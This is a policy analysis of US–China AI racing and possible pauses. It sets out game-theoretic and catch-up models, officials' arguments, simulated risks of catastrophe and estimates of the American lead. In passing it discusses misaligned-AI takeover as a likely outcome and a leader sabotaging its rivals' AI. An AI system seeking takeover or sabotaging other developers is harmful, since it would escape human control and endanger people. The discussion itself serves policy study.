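In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) used game theory to work out when self-interested countries would hold back. Their model resembles that of Armstrong and colleagues, but it allows a disaster to be worse than losing the race. A leader and a laggard each choose once whether to pause or race. A country that wins after pausing always builds safe AI, while one that wins after racing builds safe AI with probability *s*, set at 0.85, and otherwise causes a catastrophe for both.

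The choice depends on four other quantities:

- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *W* to the loser.
- *C* is the cost of a catastrophe, measured against the value of a safe victory.
- σ is uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. A higher σ makes the winner harder to predict.

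If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a country that pauses multiplies the racer's odds of winning by e^*B*, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ.

Take two equal countries, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, and suppose that a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe victory is good (*C* = 3). If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe victory, worth 0.50. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82%, but it now runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3), or 0.33. The same method gives a country's payoff in every case:

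| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| **Country races** | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Each country does best to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. This is a stag hunt, so trust would be enough to keep both from racing. In general, a country prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1,

where *P* is its own chance of winning if both make the same choice. For equal countries in this example, the threshold is 1.59. Below that, both race. Only above 8.86 would either country pause even if its rival raced.

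A lead can make a joint pause easier or harder, depending on how much the country behind fears a catastrophe. Suppose Δ is 0.2, which gives the leader an 88% chance of winning if both countries do the same thing. The leader will now pause even if the laggard races, once *C* reaches 1.35. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses, and it won't join the pause until *C* reaches 3.56. At *C* = 3, equal countries could agree to pause, but with this lead only the leader would. At *C* = 4 the lead helps, because the leader pauses whatever the laggard does and the laggard then prefers to pause too, so they no longer need to trust each other.

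A pause is easier when the stakes are lower or uncertainty is greater. For equal countries, lowering the stakes (*W*) to 0.7 reduces the threshold from 1.59 to 0.81. Doubling the uncertainty (σ) instead reduces it to 0.76.

The model simplifies a lot by assuming that the countries choose only once, that the laggard can't copy the leader, and that both consider a catastrophe equally bad. It also doesn't convert Δ into months. After a joint pause, one of the countries still wins the race safely, so the "moratorium" is closer to Plan A than to MIRI's open-ended halt. Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a moratorium now but that the room is growing, because fear of losing control has risen since 2023. Their evidence is mostly expert statements, American opinion polls and new government safety institutes. They offer little evidence about the fears of China's leaders, which matter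 most if China is the laggard.

### Letting the United States go first

Kokotajlo has changed his mind about the order of events in Plan A. Richard Ngo, a researcher who commented on drafts, criticised the plan's emphasis on a race with China, and Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should probably regulate its own companies first. It could then see what China did, and negotiate if China raced ahead. He argues that many Americans already want strict rules whatever other countries do.

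He suggests requiring frontier companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. Research and training now take perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. He expects China to catch up only a little because, as *America First* argues, a slowdown in American AI would slow Chinese AI too. He calls these ideas tentative, and the guess about China is the weakest part because nobody has tested it yet.

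In this version, the lead makes it less risky for the United States to move first, much as the leader in the game model will pause alone at a far lower *C* than either of two equal countries. The United States would still need an agreement, and China would have to follow before the lead ran out. The United States would also have reason to delay Plan A's openness until China followed, because publishing its methods would help China catch up.

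### What an agreement depends on

The case for an agreement depends on superintelligence being both near and hard to control. Mowshowitz, who takes Plan A seriously, says that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan, because the restrictions would have significant drawbacks and would solve a problem that doesn't exist yet.

Both governments also have to recognize the danger before a disaster makes it obvious. Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe their position will improve with time. They might still want a deal if they decided they couldn't catch up, but then the United States would have to give up a race it expected to win. Each country would also need to detect the other's cheating in time to respond.

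Finally, the agreement has to last as long as the safety work. Plan A allows eleven years for that work, from 2029 to 2040, so the agreement would have to survive at least one change of American president, because the Constitution bars anyone from serving more than ten years.

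## The case for keeping the lead and not slowing down

When Amodei and other executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, the leaders of the American government turned them down. These officials believe the lead itself protects the country, so they don't want to use it up on a later slowdown for safety, as people who favor building a lead first propose. The officials also expect China to keep going, distrust rules written in a hurry and do not want to delay the benefits of AI.

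### Why officials want to keep the lead

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent manages relations with China on AI. At a Breitbart News event in Washington on 8 September, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI, according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He indicated that even America's large defence budget would not protect the country. In June he had called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

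Two days after Bessent spoke, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said in an interview that the United States was about six months ahead of China, according to El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA*. He said that if the government shut the industry down, China would catch up in six months and then take a big lead, leaving Americans with no tools to defend themselves. This is a good argument against a long pause by the United States alone. But by his estimate, a three-month pause would leave about half the lead.

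Cruz also cares about whose values AI systems will carry. In June, Townhall's *Ted Cruz* (2026) reported his view that Chinese AI would spread surveillance, propaganda and social control, while American AI would favour free speech and individual choice. He expected the winner to gain trillions of dollars in investment and millions of jobs.

President Trump mostly denied that AI posed a danger that called for slowing down. When a reporter asked on 10 September whether AI might lead to human extinction, he said he had no such concern and worried only about failing to "win AI" (Sanger and Volz, *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*). Four days later he called an AI takeover a "HOAX" on social media and wrote that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*,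 2026). The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience over speakerphone that Amodei's essay would not stop American progress.

### Hasty rules and the cost of delay

House Speaker Mike Johnson's objection was partly about who should decide. On CNN on 13 September, he warned against Congress "imposing some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). He argued that the companies disagreed about what the safeguards should be and that Congress knew less about the technology than they did. Bessent raised a related worry on 15 September, telling the House Financial Services Committee that the large AI companies might capture their regulators and stifle competition, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety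 in tech race with China*. A hasty moratorium with no end date could also outlast the emergency that prompted it, because Congress would have to pass another law to lift it.

Johnson did not object to companies slowing down on their own. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he told reporters on 15 September, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with his main argument, because if every leading American company slowed down voluntarily, China would gain just as much ground as it would under a moratorium. A voluntary slowdown would be easier to reverse than a moratorium, but competition between the companies would make it harder to start.

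Delay could lead to more deaths as well as slower growth, though these officials talked mainly about jobs, innovation and security. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to six million more deaths, even though patients would keep the benefits of existing models during a pause. But with about eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average. The deaths caused by delay are therefore a strong reason not to pause only if the risk of extinction is tiny or a pause would hardly reduce it.

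### Which parts are facts and which are values

Much of the officials' case consists of factual claims that could be wrong: China will not slow down, a small lead decides who is secure, and the risk of an accident is manageable. But their preference for a higher risk of accident over a Chinese lead is a value judgement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth expressed it openly when he ordered the military to put AI into a range of its systems, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, Lawfare).

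Cruz made a similar judgement when he said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese, as CBS News reported. That preference makes sense if the robots obey the country that built them, but their origin hardly matters if nobody controls them.

Whether racing is better depends partly on how likely China is to overtake a slower United States and how much one values a safe Chinese lead. As a rough illustration, suppose that racing carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and slowing down a 5% chance, whichever country ends up ahead, and that the United States is certain to stay ahead if it races. Suppose also that a safe American lead is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. If China is certain to overtake a slower United States, racing is better for anyone who values a safe Chinese lead at less than about 0.95. If China has only a 10% chance of overtaking,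 that threshold falls to about 0.47.

People can therefore agree about how bad a Chinese lead would be and still disagree about whether to slow down. Amodei agreed with Bessent in his September essay that such a lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. He wants to slow down anyway, because he thinks that the risk of an accident is high and that the United States can give up some of its lead and still stay ahead.

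### Whether China would refuse

Bessent told the Breitbart audience that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Nobody had tested this claim by making China an offer. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argued that China's rulers have a selfish reason to negotiate, since an AI that escaped control and caused chaos across the country could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. The party probably worries less about Chinese companies, which it thinks it can control, than about an American company rushing out a dangerous model.

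The think tank also cited two conditions that Chinese state television had set before the September talks. Negotiators would have to separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and American rules would have to bind American companies too. The think tank considered the second mostly met. That seems generous, since its examples include investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general and an Illinois law that will not require outside audits until 2028.

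Bessent could reply that China has already signalled that it won't agree to a slowdown. On 14 September a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power and will follow his own agenda. Even Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown might be the wrong way to approach China.

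Bessent's prediction is therefore reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The Foreign Ministry was responding to a debate in which Amodei had just called for democracies to keep as large a lead as possible. An American offer to accept equal limits would be a different proposal, though China might refuse that too. If it did accept, Xi could probably impose a slowdown more easily than an American president could. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that Trump said in November that whatever Xi says is law in China.

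### What it would mean to win

Trump's slogan is that whoever wins AI wins, and his administration's AI Action Plan compares the contest to the space race. The law professors Arbel and Tokson object that the space race had a clear end, the Moon landing, and the AI race has none. In their view, both countries will keep developing new capabilities and learning from each other. A country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission, and they argue that officials who want this should tell the public.

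They also doubt that racing ahead widens the gap for long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how it worked, but competitors learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, where progress depends on factories and skills that are hard to copy. This suggests a lead in chipmaking would last longer than a lead in models.

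Recursive self-improvement is the best reason to think a small lead could become permanent, because the country that starts first might keep pulling away. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns usually diminish, that chips and electricity would limit progress, and that a rival would soon catch up once its own systems began improving themselves. But they are less convincing about the period before the rival caught up, when the leading country could do lasting damage, for example by disabling its rival's defences.

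People are most likely to lose control of AI while it is improving itself, so the prospect of self-improvement is a reason to slow down as well as the best reason to race. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, compared the race to driving towards a cliff, where the winner is the first to go over, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*.

Most of the officials' argument would hold even if they stopped talking about winning. Cruz fears that Americans would be unable to defend themselves if China got ahead, which could happen at any time, even if the race has no end.

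### From better models to national power

Having the best models does not automatically make a country the most powerful. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he notes that one country might lead on benchmarks while another uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He would ask whether an advantage works outside tests, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it will last past the next model release.

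Bessent and Cruz probably have their strongest case on cyberattacks, which require software and computers but few factories. Bauschard accepts that China would have a serious advantage if its AI could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect, stop or recover from. But a country a few months behind on general benchmarks might still have good defences. To show that a small Chinese lead would be decisive, officials would need to identify the capabilities that matter and explain why defenders could not keep up. In their September statements, they spoke mostly of China winning or pulling away.

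Bessent weakened his own case when he told the House committee that Chinese developers "steal" from American models by distilling them. Casar and *America First* both conclude from this copying that an American pause would slow China too.

### Changes by December

Trump sounded more open to regulation in a CBS *60 Minutes* interview broadcast on 8 November. He said "I don't mind guardrails", but did not want rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position", according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He also said he would work with Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections. When the interviewer, Ross Douthat, mentioned that some executives put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10%, Trump replied that the risk was less real than people claimed.

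Two days later Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two governments would exchange methods for testing models and alert each other to serious incidents. He made no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. Johnson had repeated his opposition to a moratorium in late September, after Xi's visit to Washington. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials and AI companies set dates for audits and internal controls at a 3 December meeting about their accord. They announced no limit on the pace of development.

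The administration had therefore become more willing to accept safety measures, but not to slow down. These positions are compatible. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told CBS News that each country could keep advancing AI while reducing the risks in its own interest, whatever the other did. Vesti.bg's *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки* reported that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump will still be able to veto their bills.

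### Why a larger lead would not bring a pause

If people who think this way govern the leading country, concentrating AI development there will not produce a pause. It might even make one less likely, because a government opposed to slowing down would control more of the world's frontier AI.

Bessent and Amodei both want to keep advanced chips from China, so their disagreement is easy to miss while the American lead is still growing. Amodei wants the controls partly so that the United States can slow down, and Bessent wants them so that it can stay ahead. American support for export controls is therefore poor evidence that the government would later agree to a pause.

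Like the people Qian asked, these officials seem unclear about how far ahead is far enough. On 10 September Cruz argued the United States could not risk stopping because it was only six months ahead. The same day Trump said it was ahead by "a pretty good period", and he did not want to slow down either.

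## How long a leader can stop before it is overtaken

Senator Cruz assumed that if the United States stopped, China would catch up in six months, the length of the American lead. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) puts the lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted United States. If so, building a lead now and pausing later could allow twice as much time for safety work as Cruz's assumption implies. The longer estimate assumes that much of China's progress comes from copying American models, and that China could not copy models the United States had not yet built.

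### The catch-up formula

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turned this idea into a formula. Suppose a follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount *a* each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share *d* of the remaining gap *G*. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks at a rate of *a* + *dG* per month. A small step of size *g* therefore takes *g*/(*a* + *dG*) months, and adding up all the steps until the gap is zero gives the catch-up time:

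*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*d*, where *u* = *dG*/*a*.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, *G* is the gap at the moment the leader stops, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at that moment. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, it was moving at speed *a* + *dG*, so the lead in months was *L* = *G*/(*a* + *dG*). Dividing one by the other gives

*T*/*L* = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

The ratio is 1 if the follower copies nothing, and it keeps rising as copying becomes more important.

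If the lead is 6 months and the catch-up time is 12, the ratio is 2, which requires *u* to be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies *u*/(1 + *u*), or about 80%, of the follower's progress before the halt. Each month, the follower makes one month's worth of the leader's progress, 0.8 by copying and 0.2 through its own research. In the first six months after the halt, it closes about 4.1 months of the gap. The remaining 1.9 months' worth takes another six months because the follower slows as less is left to copy, eventually to a fifth of its original speed.

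With less diffusion, most of the extra time disappears. The formula gives these catch-up times, in months:

| Share of follower's progress from diffusion | 4-month lead | 6-month lead | 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 12.1 | 16.1 |
| 90% | 10.2 | 15.4 | 20.5 |

The table holds the lead fixed, but a follower that copied less would normally be further behind, so the table doesn't show that copying is good for the leader.

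### Whether a year is realistic

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption based on a rough estimate by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the model's parameters to reproduce it. For the follower to take 12 months to catch up, diffusion must supply 94% of its progress if the lead is four months, and 58% if the lead is eight months. The formula is therefore most useful for testing whether the estimate is plausible.

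Given China's compute, 12 months seems somewhat too long an estimate of its catch-up time. In Gan's full model, compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of compute. A follower takes 12 months to catch up if its own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, which requires 1.7% of the leader's compute. China probably has more than that. 80,000 Hours estimates that it has a sixteenth of American compute. If that is right and China uses its compute equally well, its own research would run at a quarter of the American speed. Gan calculates a catch-up time of 9.1 months for a follower at 27%, so China would need slightly over nine months. With a tenth of American compute, it would need between eight and nine months.

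Evidence about copying supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But even a company that understood a new method immediately would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests they can't copy most of what they need to know.

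Epoch AI guesses that distillation is worth several times a company's own compute. In Gan's model, a follower that gets 80% of its progress from diffusion moves five times as fast as it could alone, and it would need 25 times the compute to reach that speed without diffusion. The 80% figure therefore looks high, though the comparison is loose because distillation is only one form of diffusion.

Some evidence suggests that catching up could take longer than the length of the lead. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that the best Chinese model was four to five months behind, but that Chinese companies would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview only about nine to eleven months after its announcement. That projection assumes that American companies continue developing AI, so it doesn't directly estimate what would happen after a halt.

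Eight to ten months is probably a better guess than twelve, though the uncertainty is large. *America First* proposed measuring how much of each Chinese model's ability comes from American models, which would reduce that uncertainty. The formula also assumes that knowledge leaks gradually. If China stole the best American model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it could close the gap at once. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a hostile state.

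A longer lead would allow a longer pause, but the pause could not necessarily be twice as long as the lead. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by enforcing export controls and stopping distillation. If China then got only 20% of its progress from diffusion, it would take about 13 months to close a 12-month lead.

### Slowing down without stopping

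A leader that slows down rather than stops may never lose its lead. Suppose the leader moves at speed *v*, the follower moves at speed *a* on its own, and copying closes a fraction *d* of the gap *G* each month. The gap then changes by *v* − *a* − *dG* each month and settles at (*v* − *a*)/*d*. If *v* is less than *a*, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader finishes first. Otherwise the leader stays in front indefinitely, because copying the leader's model can't take the follower past it.

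In the example with a six-month lead, the leader could slow to a fifth of its old speed. If only half of the follower's progress came from diffusion, the leader could go no lower than half speed.

A leading country that slows down now will have less time for a full pause later, even if it never falls behind. If the leader in the example moved at half speed, its lead would shrink from six months' worth of progress to about 2.2, and its catch-up time would fall from 12 months to less than seven.

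When compute is growing, the threshold is easier to express as a share of compute. If both countries do equally good research, the leader has to put at least as much compute into making models more capable as the follower does. A leader with ten times the follower's compute can therefore cut this research to a tenth of its usual amount. Companies in Gan's model normally spend half their compute on it, so the minimum would be 5% of the leader's compute, or about 3% if the leader had sixteen times as much as the follower. Gan's own minimum is only 0.86%, because the follower in that model gets so little from its own research.

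A proposal from the AI Futures Project comes close to this limit. Once AI can fully automate software engineering, companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The American lead would be fairly safe on Gan's assumptions, but the United States would have no room for error if China had a tenth of its compute.

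### What a month of lead is worth

Kokotajlo and his co-authors fear that a six-month lead could become an enormous gap once AI systems do the research, and Gan models that acceleration. The model covers a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project. Compute grows eightfold over that time, according to Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), and better models make research ten times as fast for the same amount of compute. Together these changes make progress about 28 times as fast by the end. The first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

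A follower that stayed exactly six months behind the leader would at first trail by about 6% of the total distance to AI better than any human scientist. By the time the leader got there, the follower would trail by about 70% of that distance.

IFP finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automating AI research but says that it is less well understood how much this will speed up AI development. A large speedup could also widen the lead. Epoch AI expects companies with more compute to run more automated researchers, so they could pull further ahead even if the ratio of their compute to their rivals' stayed the same.

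Compute also accumulates during a pause. After a year, the leader in Gan's model has four times as much compute and can do research twice as fast. A takeoff that would have taken 18 months then takes just over 11, so a 12-month pause delays the end of the takeoff by only about five months. The leader gets a year for safety research but has less time to react during the dangerous takeoff that follows.

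Because the follower's compute also grows, its catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, even if the gap between the countries' models stayed the same. Comparing models alone would therefore overstate how long a country with an old lead could stop before being overtaken.

### What a year's pause might achieve

Gan also simulated several policies for a leader whose rival keeps racing. In the simulation, a catastrophe can come from using powerful AI or from training even more powerful AI. Safety research lowers both risks, but the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. The table gives the chance of a global catastrophe if the danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff, and if it continues until both have.

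| Leader's policy | Danger ends with first arrival | Danger continues until both arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute used for customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Only older models may assist AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly limit on risk | 97% | 99% |

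A one-year pause without safety research lowers the risk from 80% to 71%, while one devoted to safety research lowers it to 29%. The second pause moves all the compute from capability research to safety, which gives safety research eleven times as much as before. This only about doubles the speed of learning, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns to compute.

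None of these figures is a forecast. The AI Futures Project chose the starting point, a 75% risk from the leader's own full-speed takeoff, as an example. The benefit of a pause is also partly built into the model. The Project guessed that limits on each company's risk could lower the total risk to about 40%, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause with ordinary safety work would have the same effect. The simulation therefore compares policies on the assumption that a year of safety research would work, and it can't test that assumption.

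Researchers who have planned in detail for a short lead are less hopeful. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead and willing to use most of that time for safety. According to the plan, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome. In Gan's simulation, a joint pause of the same length lowers the risk only from 29% to 27%, so an agreement would help mainly by allowing a longer pause.

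### How a domestic rule can raise global risk

The monthly risk limit forces developers to slow down whenever the danger exceeds a ceiling, and it moves the compute this frees into safety research. In Gan's model, the limit lowers the leader's own risk from 75% to 65%, but with a rival racing, it raises the global risk from 80% to 97%.

The rule has this effect because it slows the leader most near the end of the takeoff, when the danger is greatest. The follower isn't bound by the limit, so it draws almost level, with AI that is about as powerful but has had much less safety work. If the leader halted when the gap was smallest, the follower could catch up in a month and a half. The chance that the follower causes a catastrophe rises from 13% in the full-speed race to 47%. Both countries also spend longer with very dangerous AI before either finishes.

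The AI Futures Project thinks a risk limit is the best kind of domestic rule, if governments can run it well. Outside experts would estimate each company's risk, and the government would cap it at perhaps 1% a month. The Project prefers this to a fixed limit on research compute because more of the slowdown would come at the end, when mistakes are most dangerous and AI can help most with safety. A risk limit would also reward companies for choosing safer designs or withdrawing a model that misbehaved.

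The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because The Project would loosen the limit if China sped up, while Gan's simulated rule would not. Gan's result is therefore a good argument against a limit that stays fixed whatever the rival does, but not against every risk limit. Spreading the delay over the whole takeoff does better in the simulation. If the leader spends 5% of its compute on capability research throughout, the global risk is 41%, although about three-quarters of that comes from the follower.

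### If finishing first does not end the danger

The 29% figure assumes that once the leader completes its takeoff, the follower's AI can no longer cause a catastrophe. Gan suggests the leader might use its AI for some kind of defensive intervention. Without this assumption, the risk after a unilateral pause is 94%, because the follower continues its takeoff and does less safety work during it.

The alignment roadmap describes several ways the leader might make the assumption true. If it found a cheap way to make advanced AI safe, it could give the method to its rivals and hope that they used it. It could try to stay so far ahead that a dangerous rival system didn't matter. It could also seek rules that applied to everyone, or sabotage its competitors. The United States and China would have to agree on any common rules, and sabotage could lead to war between them. A country that paused alone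 to avoid negotiating with its rival might therefore still need the rival's cooperation at the end.

Sharing safety research would help a lot in the model. The 94% falls to 62% if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, and to 47% if the follower instead adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. The roadmap also describes a developer that stops, lets its competitors pass and gives its safety work to whoever is in front. If that worked, the catch-up time would no longer limit how long the developer could pause. But the roadmap calls this approach politically unlikely, and a rival might not use the work properly.

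### Pausing early or late

The roadmap's default is a version of the surgical pause. A company would stop when its AI can take over both AI research and safety research, and would keep some of its lead so that those systems wouldn't have to rush. Keeping some of the lead also protects the company if it overestimates how long its rival needs to catch up. If it plans to pause for twelve months because it expects catching up to take that long, and the rival needs only eight, the rival will pass it four months before it meant to restart.

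Stopping that late is risky because, before the planned point, developers could lose control of their AI or a government could change its mind. The AI Futures Project would slow development sharply earlier, once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether a sharp slowdown today would help, but they all favour trying a moderate one now so that governments and companies learn how to run it.

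In Gan's simulation, the best time for a unilateral pause depends on how fast AI improves. It is the very beginning of an 18-month takeoff but almost 15 months into a 36-month one, where the remaining risk is 49% instead of 29%. However, the simulation assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive throughout, so it leaves out the main reason for pausing late, which is that better AI could speed up safety research.

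Poor security strengthens the case for slowing down early. The roadmap suggests that if China advances mainly with stolen or leaked American work, American companies might move only as fast as China could on its own and lose almost none of their lead. The AI Futures Project adds that racing ahead with poor security might give China superhuman AI soon after American companies built it. If the companies slowed down while improving their security, they might have a larger lead when it mattered most.

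The time available also depends on who is pausing. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) allowed two to nine months for a leading company acting alone and one to three years if the American government secured the time. A catch-up time of eight to ten months is shorter than the one year at the low end of the government range.

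## How large the American lead is and whether it can be widened

That catch-up time assumes an American lead of about six months, but estimates range from a few weeks to nine months. America's advantage in compute is much larger, and most proposals for widening the lead are ways to turn more of that advantage into better models.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale, it found that Chinese models since 2023 have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored about 145, slightly below the 147 of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

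The American government runs its own tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, as if the models were students sitting an exam. In its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. The Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from December overall and one from February in hacking.

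| Estimate | Date | Basis | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Models to December 2025 | Index of many benchmarks | 7 months on average |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2026 | An executive's judgement | About 6 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months, 4 in hacking |
| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | Dozens of tests | 6.5 months |
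| ChinaTalk | Late 2026 | Epoch AI's average plus unreleased models | About 9 months |

Epoch AI also compares closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It put open models three months behind in late 2025 and four months behind in May 2026. The strongest open models of early 2026 were probably Chinese, so on this index China may recently have been closer to four months behind than seven.

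### Why the estimates disagree

The measured size of the lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about two months behind. On all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, V4 was within three points of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model at the time. But on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so unpublished tests are better evidence.

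CAISI has an incentive to find a large gap. Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI describes its parent agency's work as advancing American leadership in AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while an independent index shows it roughly constant. However, CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes cherry-picking less likely.

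Views of the American lead differed most over Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released in July 2026. The model beat the best public American models in a test of web page coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Shen, in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that the gap had shrunk to "a matter of weeks". A week after the release, British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. It also failed all 41 attempts to take full control of a target program, which the best models managed about half the time. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, noted that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

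Other estimates express the gap as a percentage, which can make it look tiny. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford HAI's report. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet China Daily, put it at about 3%.

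The gap between two models' test scores depends on how hard the questions are, as well as on the models' abilities. CAISI estimates that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. On an easy task that V4 solves 97% of the time, the gap would be less than three points.

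Most published estimates also compare only released models. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Six to nine months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the American lead in general ability. The gap is small in competition mathematics and probably larger in long software projects.

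### How far behind China is in compute

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Colossus 2 is the world's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Horinger's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Google had a site of that size in August 2024, and Epoch AI found that the capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since then.

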